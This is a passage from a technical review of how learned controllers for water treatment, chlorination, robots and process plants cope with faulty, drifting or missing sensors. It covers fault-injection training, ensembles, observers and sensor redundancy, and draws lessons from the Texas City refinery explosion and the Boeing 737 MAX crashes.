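Adil and Vilanova then used the same network in two more aerated tanks without retraining it. This lowered the plant's cost index by 1.47 per cent and slightly improved the quality of its outgoing water. It also added two oxygen sensors that need maintenance. If all three sensors were electrochemical and drifted low, as the Bromma sensor mostly did, the plant would waste air in all three tanks, which could easily cancel out the saving in the cost index.

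Sacile (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Optimising Water Management and Control in Critical Infrastructures*, trained two reinforcement-learning agents on a linear model of aeration, using operating data from the water company SUEZ. In simulation, the agents used less energy than the existing control and kept oxygen stable as electricity price and incoming load changed. These results don't show how the agents would perform as a probe fouls.

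Yang and colleagues reviewed research from 2015 to 2024 and found a similar imbalance, with work on anomaly detection growing sharply and work on fault-tolerant controllers growing more slowly. They also judged that methods from simulation studies are generally inadequate for full-scale plants.

Chemical dosing has the same weakness. Many drinking-water plants add a coagulant, which makes fine particles clump together, and set the dose partly from the turbidity of the incoming water. If scale on the instrument's window raises the reading, a controller that follows it adds too much coagulant. If the scale lowers the reading, the dose may be too small and particles can pass into the filters. A dosing policy trained on years of such readings could also learn the effects of the cleaning schedule, raising the dose as the window fouls and lowering it after each cleaning.

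### Chlorine in drinking water

Underdosing is more dangerous with a disinfectant. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to add chlorine at five points in a simulated pipe network. Every five minutes, the controller received readings from 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters. The target chlorine concentration was 0.2 to 0.4 mg/L. Pathogens or organic matter occasionally contaminated the simulated water.

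Two standard training methods produced controllers that added almost no chlorine. They scored well on cost, and also on keeping chlorine within its limits, partly because the incoming water already contained some. Their infection-risk score was 5.16, the same as for a very small constant dose. A method that introduced the objectives one at a time lowered that score to 3.63 but broke the chlorine limits more often. None of the methods optimised infection risk directly, because the contamination was random.

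The training objectives caused these failures, as the experiments did not include faulty sensors. But the failures show that a controller's chlorine measurements can look satisfactory while it protects people poorly. A biased sensor could produce the same result even in a well-trained controller. If the controller holds the reading at 0.3 mg/L and the sensor reads 0.15 mg/L too high, the true concentration is 0.15 mg/L, which is below the minimum.

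The direction of a sensor's error matters especially for detecting contamination. The controller cannot measure pathogens, so it relies on signs such as a fall in chlorine, which organic matter uses up. If a film on the sensor lowers the chlorine reading, the controller can respond as if the water were contaminated and add more chlorine, which costs money and can raise the level of harmful by-products. A sensor that reads high or has frozen at a normal value can hide a real fall in chlorine, so the controller adds too little when the water needs more.

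## Training controllers to tolerate corrupted and missing measurements

The studies of learned aeration and chlorination control in the previous section did not test their controllers with faulty sensors. Designers can include sensor faults in training so that the controller copes with them even if no alarm detects them. Researchers have tried injecting simulated faults, removing inputs at random, giving the policy a memory, training against the worst possible error, and letting the controller adapt during operation. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, and it is much stronger for missing readings than for biased ones.

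### Injecting faults during training

Fault injection needs a simulator, because the training program has to know the true value as well as the reading. It works as follows:

1. Choose at random which sensor fails, when, how and for how long.
2. At each step, simulate the process and add the fault to the reading.
3. Let the policy act on the faulty reading.
4. Calculate the reward from the true value.
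5. Adjust the policy towards the actions that earned more reward, and repeat.

If the reward in step 4 came from the faulty reading, the policy would learn to keep the reading at its setpoint, which hides a bias just as integral action does.

The length of simulated faults matters as well as their frequency. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) simulated road sensors that failed in bursts. In one scenario, a working sensor had a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step and a failed one had a 5 per cent chance of recovering, so each sensor was out for about a sixth of the time, with an average outage of 20 steps. Another scenario made both probabilities ten times smaller, which left the share of time unchanged but lengthened the average outage to 200 steps. For a policy that acts once a minute, the average outage would last 20 minutes in the first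 scenario and more than three hours in the second.

The mix of sensor faults and real upsets in training also affects the policy, and adding more faults can weaken its response to real upsets. Suppose a low oxygen reading can come from either a biased sensor or a real overload, and the policy can't distinguish them. If the training runs contain four sensor faults for every overload, and the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best action is to add only a fifth of the air that an overload needs. In a plant where overloads are four times as common as sensor faults, the best action would be to add four fifths of that air.

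Injecting sensor biases during training doesn't necessarily teach a policy to correct them. The satellite agent described earlier trained with gyroscope errors that changed between episodes, but it still performed badly.

### Removing inputs at random

To prepare a controller for missing values, designers can replace randomly chosen inputs with a placeholder throughout training. A single network then learns to work with many combinations of sensors, so designers do not need to train a separate network for each one.

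Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, explain how to choose the placeholder. It should lie outside the normal range, so that the network can't confuse it with a real reading. If the removals are also unrelated to the inputs and the target, an ideally trained network satisfies

prediction with a placeholder for A = best prediction from the other inputs alone

The recommended placeholder for a missing reading is −1 if readings are scaled to between 0 and 1, and 10 or −10 if they are expressed as standard deviations from the average. The average is a poor placeholder because, if the average oxygen reading is 2.0 mg/L, an input of 2.0 could mean either a normal tank or a failed sensor. In simulated prediction tasks with nine inputs and up to three missing, out-of-range placeholders generally worked better than averages.

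A flag, an extra input that shows whether a sensor is working, serves the same purpose. In the earlier example with two equally weighted thermometers, a network with flags can learn to double B's weight when A fails, which restores the full response to a temperature change. A linear policy can't do this, because a flag can only add a constant to its action.

Real sensors often fail for reasons connected with the process. For example, dirty feed is more likely to plug an analyzer's sample line, so a missing reading is evidence about the feed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest marking such gaps in the training data with a separate placeholder. They also recommend removing inputs together if they are likely to fail together, such as those from sensors on a shared cable.

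#### A walking robot with failed sensors

The strongest physical test of random sensor removal used Cassie, a two-legged robot. Peri, Pandit and colleagues trained its walking policy in simulation while randomly removing sensors, and gave the network a flag for each sensor (*Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*). They then switched off up to four leg sensors on the real robot.

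Under an ordinary policy, the robot fell when either shin sensor failed and its readings became zero. The policy with the new training kept it walking, even with all four sensors missing. At the instructed speed, the robot should have covered 2.43 metres in 9.72 seconds. It took 9.2 to 9.3 seconds with one shin sensor missing and 7.7 seconds with all four sensors missing, so it walked faster than instructed. Each measured time is the average of only two trials.

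The training did not reduce the robot's accuracy in following its speed command when all sensors worked, but it took more computing time, at 10.1 seconds compared with 8.0 for the ordinary policy. Across the team's experiments with another training method, the new design lengthened training by an average of 72 per cent, although one simulated robot accounted for much of the increase.

Peri and colleagues also tried substituting estimates for the missing readings. In simulation, using a separate network to estimate them from the ten previous states worked better than replacing them with zeros, but worse than training the controller with readings randomly removed. They suggest that errors in the estimates push the robot into unfamiliar states, where the estimates become even less accurate.

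The policy had to know which sensors had failed, so this method doesn't help with an undetected bias. The team never removed a sensor on a motor-driven joint or one that the robot's lower-level controller needed. An equivalent test in an aeration tank would remove supporting measurements but keep the oxygen reading that the lower-level controller uses.

### Inferring the missing state from history

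A policy with memory can use earlier readings to estimate a quantity that it can't currently measure. *MEMBOT* (2025), a paper on robots with intermittent sensors, cites several studies in which memoryless policies were inadequate for this task.

In the experiments by Vogt-Lowell and colleagues described earlier, transformers handled sensor dropout best. The team attributes this to a transformer's ability to pick out the valid readings in its stored window and skip the gaps. A recurrent network has to update its internal state at every step, even when data are missing, and may lose information as a result. One transformer variant did poorly throughout, probably because it processed each sensor's history separately before combining the histories.

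The paper tested only very short, flagged dropouts, although its title mentions sensor drift. The team divided the sensors of each robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, into three groups. At each step, a working group had a 55 per cent chance of failing and a failed group had a 90 per cent chance of recovering. The average group outage therefore lasted 1.1 steps, and only one in 10,000 lasted five steps or more. In a controller that runs every minute, an analyzer that fails for three hours leaves a gap of 180 steps. Once the gap is longer than the window of stored readings, even a transformer has no valid reading from that analyzer to use.

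Their mathematical guarantee has a similar limit. The formula given earlier covers the average loss of reward. To allow for bad luck, the full result adds a margin, and the loss stays below the total with probability 1 − δ:

loss ≤ limit on average loss + C × [√(2τ × ln(2/δ) / (1 − γ²)) + (4/3) × τ × ln(2/δ)]

C is an upper limit on the loss from a single wrong action, and γ is the discount factor. τ is roughly the number of steps before the process and the pattern of failures no longer depend on where they started. Long outages make τ large. The bracket can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which corresponds to the greatest possible loss at every step.

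With the experiment's γ of 0.99 and 95 per cent certainty, the bracket is 24 when τ is 1 and reaches its maximum of 100 when τ is about 9. For outages that last hundreds of steps, the guarantee is therefore no better than assuming the worst throughout. The proof also assumes that failures are unrelated to the state of the process, and the plugged sample line would violate that assumption.

*OnDeFog* (2026) adds a policy input that counts consecutive missed observations, so the policy can learn to treat a value from two steps ago differently from one that is twenty steps old. A process controller could use the age of an analyzer result in the same way. The evaluation used three simulated robots.

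### Training against the worst error

Worst-case training sets a limit on each sensor's error and then alternates between two steps. A search program, or a second network, looks for the errors within those limits that reduce the reward most. The training program then adjusts the policy to do as well as possible against them. In short, the aim is to

maximise, over all policies, the lowest reward that any permitted error can cause

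This training protects against a lasting bias as well as noise, if the search can hold an error constant. But the policy may learn to ignore the sensor. Monroy, Paco and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Long-Term Autonomy*, warn that an agent trained this way can become insensitive to real changes in its surroundings.

The loop-gain formulas from the section on feedback show when this happens. Suppose the largest upset would shift the oxygen level by D without control, and the bias can be as large as b. For a policy with a loop gain L and no integral action,

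worst deviation = (D + L × b) / (1 + L)

The worst deviation is a weighted average of D and b. If D is 0.5 mg/L and b is 0.3, a loop gain of 4 gives a worst deviation of 0.34 mg/L, compared with 0.5 without feedback. If b is 0.8, the same gain gives 0.74, so the best gain is zero and the policy stops responding to the oxygen reading. A later upset of 1.0 mg/L would then go uncorrected, whereas a policy with a gain of 4 and a healthy sensor would reduce it to 0.2. Engineers should therefore base the error limits on measured sensor drift, because a generous safety margin can make control worse.

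### Adapting after deployment

Lemmel and colleagues point out that fault training protects only against the kinds of fault its designers anticipated. A controller that keeps learning could in principle handle others. Ahmed, Quiones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020) simulated such a controller for an aircraft's fuel tanks in *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. The controller operated for 512 steps, fitted a new model to the recorded data, trained on the model for 2,048 steps and then repeated the cycle.

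That approach suits the worn engines and clogged valves in the study because such faults change which action is best. When only a sensor fails, the process still needs the same actions, so conventional fault-tolerant control keeps the control law unchanged and corrects the measurement.

A controller can also discard suspicious readings while it runs. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses an agent's learned model of its surroundings to measure how surprising each input is and reject the most surprising ones. This preserved performance under several kinds of noise in simulated driving and safety tasks. Slow drift is probably harder to detect, as it was for the anomaly detectors described earlier.

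#### The self-repairing ensemble

The method of Lemmel and colleagues keeps adjusting a group of recurrent networks without any outside instruction:

1. Before training, hide a different random subset of the inputs from each network, then train them all to imitate an expert policy.
2. During operation, have each network propose an action and state its uncertainty as a variance.
3. Combine the proposals one at a time, giving confident networks more weight.
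4. Carry out the combined action, or consensus.
5. Adjust every network slightly towards the consensus, with the largest adjustments for the least confident networks.

The combination in step 3 starts with the first network's proposal and uses

k = consensus variance / (consensus variance + next network's variance)

new consensus = old consensus + k × (next network's action − old consensus)

If a sensor fails, the networks that never received its readings still output sensible actions. The affected networks should become uncertain and lose influence, and step 5 then retrains them.

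The team tested three faults on simulated robots.

| Robot and fault | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, one joint angle shifted by 0.1 | Unable to walk | Close to original performance if each network saw 50 or 70% of the inputs, no recovery if it saw all of them |
| Four-legged robot, another joint angle fixed at zero | Large loss of reward | Partial recovery |
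| Two-legged robot, growing random noise on two inputs | Earlier collapse | Much greater distance before collapse |

The paper shows recovery in charts but gives no percentage. In the first test, controllers recovered over 100 episodes of adaptation, with three random starts for each design. A continuous plant can't restart a hundred times while its controller learns. The third test is the closest to gradual deterioration, but the paper describes the noise as averaging zero, whereas a fouled probe's error is one-sided.

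#### When the consensus is biased

The ensemble has no outside reference, so it recovers only if the consensus is roughly right. Suppose five networks control the heated vessel from the earlier examples, and two of them rely on a thermometer that reads 5 °C too high. Those two propose closing the valve by 10 per cent, while the other three correctly propose no change. If all five are equally confident, averaging their proposals closes the valve by 4 per cent.

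The sequential formula can give a worse result. With equal variances, k is 0.5 at every stage, so the last network gets half the weight, the fourth a quarter and the first a sixteenth. The consensus closes the valve by 7.5 per cent if the two misled networks come last, even though most of the networks are right, but by only 1.25 per cent if those two come first. Lemmel and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters, but they kept it fixed and left other orders for future work.

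Step 5 then moves the three correct networks towards the wrong action. As they learn, the disagreement that could have warned an operator disappears. The networks could realistically be equally confident under slow drift, which often leaves a network's uncertainty unchanged. In the first robot test, by contrast, the shift was severe enough to stop the robot from walking.

Faults with a common cause are especially dangerous, and sensors of the same type can drift together, as the pH sensors at Eawag did. If three sensors drift and each network has a 50 per cent chance of using any given sensor, a network has a one in eight chance of avoiding all three. In an ensemble of ten, there is a 26 per cent chance that every network uses at least one drifting sensor. The paper lists simultaneous faults in several sensors, and faults that depend on the controller's actions, among the cases still to test.

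### An irrigation agent with a digital twin

Giving the controller a second source of information could supply the missing reference. Monroy and colleagues did this for a simulated irrigation system in Arequipa, Peru. Every hour, an agent chose no water, a short pulse or a long pulse to try to keep soil moisture at 0.6. One agent received only readings from a drifting moisture sensor. The other also received the moisture calculated by a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real system.

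The team trained both agents for 50,000 steps on one year of weather data, then tested them on nine other years without further training.

| Result over nine years | Sensor only | Sensor and twin |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative reward | 57,556 | 415,662 |
| Typical moisture error (root mean square) | 0.476 | 0.224 |
| Water used (arbitrary units) | 156 | 716 |

The agent with the twin earned about 7.2 times as much reward as the sensor-only agent. This is an increase of 622 per cent, not the 722 per cent given in the paper. Both agents did well for about 500 days. Then the sensor-only agent's performance collapsed because the agent stopped watering when its sensor showed wet soil.

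The comparison strongly favours the twin because the same simulation produced both the true moisture and the twin's value, so the second agent received the correct value at every step. According to Monroy and colleagues, it learned to ignore its own sensor as unreliable. It therefore inherits any error in the twin. If a real twin underestimated evaporation and showed 0.6 while the soil was at 0.4, the agent would have no reason to water, and a working sensor might not change its decision. Even with a perfect twin, the typical error was more than a third of the setpoint.

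The sensor drifted by 0.001 a day, so its error reached about 3.3 by the end, more than five times the setpoint. A simple range check would have rejected its readings years earlier. The paper describes the drift as near zero in training and significant in the test, but gives the same daily rate for both. The agent may therefore have learned to discount the sensor's readings because its training included the same drift.

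The team acknowledges that the important case, an imperfect twin, still has to be tested. A useful agent would have to rely on the sensor just after calibration and on the twin once the sensor had drifted, so it would need some evidence of which one is wrong.

### Correcting the reading instead of the policy

Control engineers have an older alternative, an observer that estimates the sensor's bias as a separate number. An observer is a calculation that runs alongside the process and updates its estimates after each measurement. It assumes

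reading = true value + bias + noise

next bias = present bias + small random change

At each step the observer predicts the reading and compares it with the actual one. It then attributes part of the difference to the process and the rest to sensor bias, according to how much the designer expects each to vary. The controller receives the reading minus the estimated bias, so the control rule doesn't have to change.

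The next table compares the two approaches for an oxygen policy with a loop gain of 4 and no integral action. It shows how far the true oxygen level settles from its target after either a sensor bias of +0.5 mg/L or an upset that would raise the oxygen by 0.5 mg/L without control. The sensor is fault-free in the upset case.

| Design | After the bias (mg/L) | After the upset (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
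| Original policy | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Policy trained to respond half as strongly | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| Original policy, observer finds 0.4 of the bias and ignores the upset | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| Original policy, observer misses the bias and takes the upset for a bias of 0.4 | −0.40 | +0.42 |

Halving the controller's response reduces the harm from the bias by only a sixth but makes the error after a real upset two thirds larger. An observer that correctly estimates the bias removes most of the harm without weakening the response. If it mistakes a real rise in oxygen for bias, however, it subtracts that rise from the reading and does worse than either policy. To tell a bias from an upset, the observer needs a reliable process model or an occasional laboratory sample.

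Nuchkrua and Boonto's controller, described earlier, combines this idea with learning by updating its model of the sensors. It also widens its safety margins when measurements become improbable. When they removed either the safety margins or the limit on how fast the model can change, the controller tracked its target less well or broke its constraints. Their three tests changed either the sensors or the process, never both, so they don't show whether the controller would attribute each effect to the right cause if both changed.

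The observer's estimate, like the separate pH correction described earlier, is easier to supervise than changes spread through a network. But a network trained with measurements randomly removed has an advantage during a complete outage, when there is no reading to correct.

### Tests on process simulators

The results for sequence policies, random removal of measurements in control, and self-repairing ensembles all come from robots. A walking robot reads many related joint angles and speeds many times a second, so other sensors can often replace a missing one. An aeration tank may have a single oxygen probe, and its bacteria respond over minutes or hours. A robot also falls when its controller fails, whereas a treatment plant with a biased sensor can run badly for months.

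The Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables, would be a more relevant test. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, 2023) used it to study the loss of a feed stream but didn't include sensor faults. The researchers trained a policy on a disturbance of 65 per cent and tested it at 70 per cent. The learned policy alone corrected the smaller disturbance within a few steps but couldn't return the plant to normal flow after the larger one. Adding the output of a PID controller to the policy's action restored control.

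This result concerns process upsets, but it shows how narrow the range of reliable behaviour can be. A policy trained with sensor biases of up to 0.5 mg/L might likewise fail at 0.6 mg/L. Adding a PID controller might not help, because both controllers would act on the same faulty reading.

The simulated penicillin plant described earlier included sensor faults, but its agent had trained without them and the test mixed them with process faults. To measure the value of fault training, an engineer could run two versions of a policy on the Tennessee Eastman process, one trained with sensor faults and one without. Each would face a slow drift in a controlled measurement, and then a feed loss with all sensors healthy. Comparing the two policies in the first test would show how much the training protects against a sensor fault, and the second test would show how much it worsens the response to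 a process fault when the sensors are working.

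## Dependence on a single sensor and the value of redundancy

The observer in the previous section could not tell a sensor bias from a real upset without outside information. Simple arithmetic shows why. Once a process has settled,

measurement = process response + disturbance effect + bias

If a model predicts 2.0 mg/L of oxygen and the sensor reads 2.5 mg/L, the extra 0.5 could come from a lighter load, sensor bias or both. The true concentration is 2.5 mg/L if the load explains the whole difference, 2.0 mg/L if bias does, and 2.8 mg/L if, for example, a load effect of +0.8 combines with a bias of −0.3. Changing the air flow shows how strongly the process responds, but in a linear process it doesn't separate the load effect from the bias.

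A designer can assume that sensors change more slowly than loads and attribute every slow change in the readings to the sensor. That assumption fails when the load also changes slowly, as it did during the summer holidays at Bromma.

### What each extra measurement adds

A second sensor in the same place measures the same true value, so subtracting one reading from the other removes the process and the disturbance:

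reading A − reading B = bias of A − bias of B

A lasting difference between two sensors measuring the same quantity shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Averaging the difference over time reveals even a small bias. If each sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 mg/L, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.35 mg/L, and averaging 60 independent readings reduces this to about 0.05 mg/L.

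With a third sensor, a program can identify the faulty one by majority, because the two healthy sensors still agree. The controller can also use the median of the three readings without deciding which sensor is faulty.

A mass or energy balance can sometimes replace the second sensor. For a tank with vertical walls,

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / tank area

If the level reading stays flat while the flow meters show more liquid entering the tank than leaving, one of the instruments is wrong. This check works well over hours but poorly over weeks, because small flow errors accumulate. In a tank with an area of 50 square metres and a throughput of 100 cubic metres an hour, a 1 per cent error in one flow meter shifts the calculated level by 2 centimetres an hour, or almost half a metre a day. It would detect a stuck level gauge, but not one that drifts by a centimetre a week.

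An energy balance can also reveal a sensor fault. In a heat exchanger with little heat loss, 10 tonnes an hour of water cooling from 80 to 60 °C should warm 20 tonnes an hour of colder water by 10 °C. If the thermometers show a rise of 13 °C, the fault could be in any of the four thermometers or two flow meters. A second balance that shares only one of these instruments can narrow the search.

### A median of three

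In this invented example, the true oxygen concentration is 2.0 mg/L. Sensor B initially reads 0.05 mg/L too high, and sensor C always reads 0.05 mg/L too low. A drifting sensor's reading rises by 0.1 mg/L a week.

| Case | A | B | C | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Only A drifts, week 4 | 2.40 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 2.13 | 2.05 |
| Only A drifts, week 10 | 3.00 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 2.33 | 2.05 |
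| A and B drift, week 4 | 2.40 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 2.27 | 2.40 |
| A and B drift, week 10 | 3.00 | 3.05 | 1.95 | 2.67 | 3.00 |

When only A drifts, the median stays within the range of the two healthy sensors' readings. When A and B drift together, the median is less accurate than the average, and the majority rule flags C, the only accurate sensor, as faulty. A technician who trusted the majority rule would recalibrate C to match the other two. If a loop with integral action used the median, the true concentration would fall to 1.0 mg/L by week 10 while the median stayed at 2.0 mg/L.

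Majority voting depends on sensors failing one at a time, but the pH sensors at Eawag drifted together. Ohmura and colleagues point out that the standard simulation benchmark for treatment plants starts sensor faults independently of one another, so a method that works in the benchmark may rely on an assumption that does not hold for real sensors.

### Common causes

Engineers call a fault that affects several instruments at once a common-cause failure. Probes of the same make in the same tank grow the same biofilm. If three analyzers share a sampling line and it plugs, they all measure the same old sample, so their readings still agree. An inaccurate calibration standard can also cause a common-cause failure. If a buffer solution labelled pH 10.0 has absorbed carbon dioxide and fallen to 9.9, every probe calibrated with it will read about 0.1 too high near that point.

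Even a small share of common-cause faults removes much of the benefit of voting. Suppose each of three sensors has an undetected fault 1 per cent of the time. If the faults are independent, two or more sensors are wrong at once only 0.03 per cent of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's faults affect all three, the figure rises to about 0.12 per cent. Adding more sensors of the same kind can't bring it below 0.1 per cent.

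Using different kinds of sensor protects against shared drift better than using identical ones. The optical and electrochemical oxygen sensors at Bromma drifted mostly in opposite directions, so the difference between such a pair would grow faster than either error. Plants with identical sensors can clean and calibrate them in different weeks, so that each newly calibrated sensor's reading differs from the others by the amount of their shared drift. A majority vote would reject the newly calibrated sensor, so the maintenance record has to override the vote.

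### The Texas City refinery explosion

The Texas City refinery explosion and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when people or machines rely on one reading. Operators ran the tower at Texas City, and the 737 MAX's automatic trim followed fixed rules, so neither case involved a learned controller.

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes the faulty instruments. Operators were starting up a 170-foot distillation tower, and for about three hours they pumped in liquid while almost none flowed out. The level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet and falling, but the liquid had reached 158 feet.

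The transmitter measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged body. Once the liquid covered that body completely, the reading depended only on the liquid's density. In tests after the accident, the submerged transmitter read 100 per cent at a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. Since buoyancy is proportional to density,

reading when submerged ≈ 100% × specific gravity / 0.705

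As the furnace heated the liquid, the level reading fell from 97 to 78 per cent even though the tower was filling. The operator expected the level to drop during heating, so the trend looked normal. At the temperature in the base of the tower, the liquid's specific gravity was about 0.55, which corresponds to the 78 per cent displayed. The calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower processed a different fluid.

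None of the tower's other level instruments provided an effective check. The sight glass, a window for viewing the level, had been too dirty to read for years. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded during the night shift but never did, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. Leaking isolation valves had prevented technicians from repairing the transmitter, the alarm switch and probably the sight glass while the unit ran, so one maintenance problem affected three instruments that were supposed to check each other. BP replaced the valves for the transmitter and sight glass before the startup, but nobody repaired the transmitter or cleaned the glass afterward.

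A mass balance could have exposed the error even though the outflow meter was also wrong. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering, and the meter showed 4,100 leaving when the true outflow was probably zero. Even with the incorrect outflow reading, the balance comes to a gain of about 660 barrels an hour, which contradicts a falling level. The control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the balance.

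The CSB recommended multiple level indicators, automatic controls against overfilling and displays that show the material balance. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a 2025 CSB digest, lists that recommendation as closed after acceptable action. Neve's *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control* suggests that an AI model monitoring such balances could have prevented the disaster. Subtracting outflow from inflow would have been enough to reveal the discrepancy, although someone would still have had to act on it. Operators routinely filled the tower above the prescribed level, and the one high-level alarm that worked stayed on throughout the startup. The CSB also identified understaffing, fatigue and a poor shift handover among the causes.

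### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has two vanes, one on each side of the nose, that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack. Its MCAS software moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down at high angles, and in the original design it relied on one vane. Faulty readings from one vane contributed to the Lion Air crash in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019, which killed 157.

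A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor before an airline technician installed it. AVweb's *Lion Air* gives the error as 21 degrees. The aircraft's electronics can detect a broken circuit and mark the reading invalid, but readings from a bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor are still marked valid. The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, calls such data "valid erroneous" in its review of the aircraft.

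The false reading persisted, so whenever the pilots corrected the trim and released the switch, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later. The Indonesian investigators concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design and redundancy, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019).

The revised software compares the readings from the two vanes and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Two sensors are enough here because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, so the software doesn't have to identify the faulty vane. Similarly, two sensors may be enough for a learned plant controller that can safely hand over to the DCS. A controller that has to keep running through a fault needs a third sensor or another way to identify the faulty one.

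For smaller differences, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous output. This limits the effect of an oscillating signal, but the output can still be wrong because the previous output isn't an independent measurement. Suppose one vane reads 4 degrees too high and the true angle rises from 3 to 6 degrees. The readings are 6 and 10, the previous output was 3, and the new output is 6, which is correct. If the true angle then falls to 4, the readings are 4 and 8, and the output stays at 6, which is 2 degrees too high. The revised design also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so pilots can still control the aircraft if the comparison misses a fault.

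A newer system keeps the two vanes but adds five software checks based on how a vane should behave. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that a vane should swing briefly to a high value at take-off, then return near zero as the aircraft speeds up. After a bird strike, a vane's reading may jump to a very high value and the vane may lose the current that heats it. Unlike a comparison of two readings, these checks can identify which vane is faulty. Boeing's engineers say the checks would have caught every vane failure they found in several million flight records, but they don't give a false-alarm rate.

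FlightGlobal reports that European regulators saw no formal requirement for a third sensor and accepted the design. The FAA certified the 737-10, the first model with the new system, in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). An American law gives airlines three years from then to retrofit the rest of the MAX fleet (Aviation Week, *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*).

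An aeration tank allows a similar check. If the air flow rises sharply and the oxygen reading doesn't move within the usual time, the sensor may be stuck. A sensor with a constant bias would pass this check, because its reading would still move by the right amount.

### Voting before the network

A learned controller connected to three sensors may still rely mostly on one. If the sensors always agree during training, the controller can end up weighting them very unequally, as in the earlier example with two thermometers. If a policy gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to three oxygen sensors, a bias of +0.5 mg/L in the first has the same effect as a bias of +0.4 mg/L in all three. Equal weights would still pass on a third of the first sensor's bias, whereas taking the median would limit the error to the spread of the two healthy sensors.

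A neural network can represent the median of several sensor readings exactly, because common network units can compute the larger or smaller of two numbers. But if the sensors agree throughout training, a median and a weighted average give the same result, so the data do not favour the median. Injecting faults into one sensor at a time during training would favour it, but an engineer would still have to test what the network had learned.

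A separate voting program in the input-checking layer is easier to inspect. It passes one oxygen value to the network and raises an alarm when the sensors disagree. Engineers should apply the same vote to the training data, so that the network receives the same kind of input in training and operation. They also need to check calculated inputs, because a soft sensor that uses only oxygen sensor A lets A's readings affect the network without going through the vote.

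Voting suits only sensors that measure the same quantity in the same place. If three probes are spaced along an aeration tank, their readings differ because conditions vary along the tank, and taking the median would discard that information.

### Testing for hidden dependence

An engineer can find out how much a controller depends on each sensor by removing, freezing and biasing its inputs one at a time. Replaying stored inputs with these faults shows how the controller's action changes, and a closed-loop simulation shows how the process responds. The fault sizes should come from field records, such as the largest error found before a cleaning, and the tests should cover positive and negative biases and several loads.

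The table applies these tests to an invented oxygen policy with a loop gain of 4, no integral action and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two sensors. It shows how far the true oxygen level settles from its target of 2.0 mg/L. In the freezing test, the freeze is followed by an upset that would raise the oxygen level by 0.5 mg/L without control. With both sensors working, the same upset leaves an error of 0.10 mg/L.

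| Test | Sensor A | Sensor B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, and let the input code substitute 0 mg/L | Blowers run at their limit | +0.17 | Blowers run at their limit |
| Freeze at 2.0 mg/L before the upset | +0.36 | +0.11 | +0.50 |
| Add a bias of +0.5 mg/L | −0.36 | −0.04 | −0.40 |

These results would justify cleaning sensor A more often and marking it as a critical input, so that its loss returns control to the DCS. They would also justify replacing zero as the substitute value, because it causes more harm than a frozen reading. Sensor B adds almost no protection as a network input and would be more useful for triggering an alarm when its reading differs from sensor A's.

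A small effect from biasing a sensor doesn't justify removing it. The policy may depend on that sensor more at another load, and the operators' alarms may use it too. Testing one input at a time also misses faults that affect several sensors at once. If the controller used a median of three sensors, biasing any one of them would have almost no effect, but biasing two together would shift the oxygen by the full 0.40 mg/L. Engineers should repeat the tests on groups of sensors that share a sampling line, a make or a cleaning schedule.

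### Extra instruments, laboratory samples and safety sensors

A second sensor can reveal a sudden fault in the first within an hour, but the two may drift together. A laboratory sample isn't affected by the biofilm on the probes, so it can reveal this shared drift, but only after a delay and with its own test error.

Suppose an oxygen sensor develops two sudden faults a year that other checks miss. With weekly samples and results a day later, the plant finds each fault after 4.5 days on average, which adds up to nine days of poor control a year. A second sensor would prevent nearly all of this, so it pays for itself if those nine days cost more than the sensor's yearly cost, including purchase, cleaning and calibration. If the main problem is slow fouling, a second sensor of the same type may add little, and the money is better spent on samples and cleaning.

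Sampling is too slow when danger develops within hours. At Texas City a tower overfilled in a single morning, and at Buncefield a petrol tank overflowed two and a half hours after its gauge stuck.

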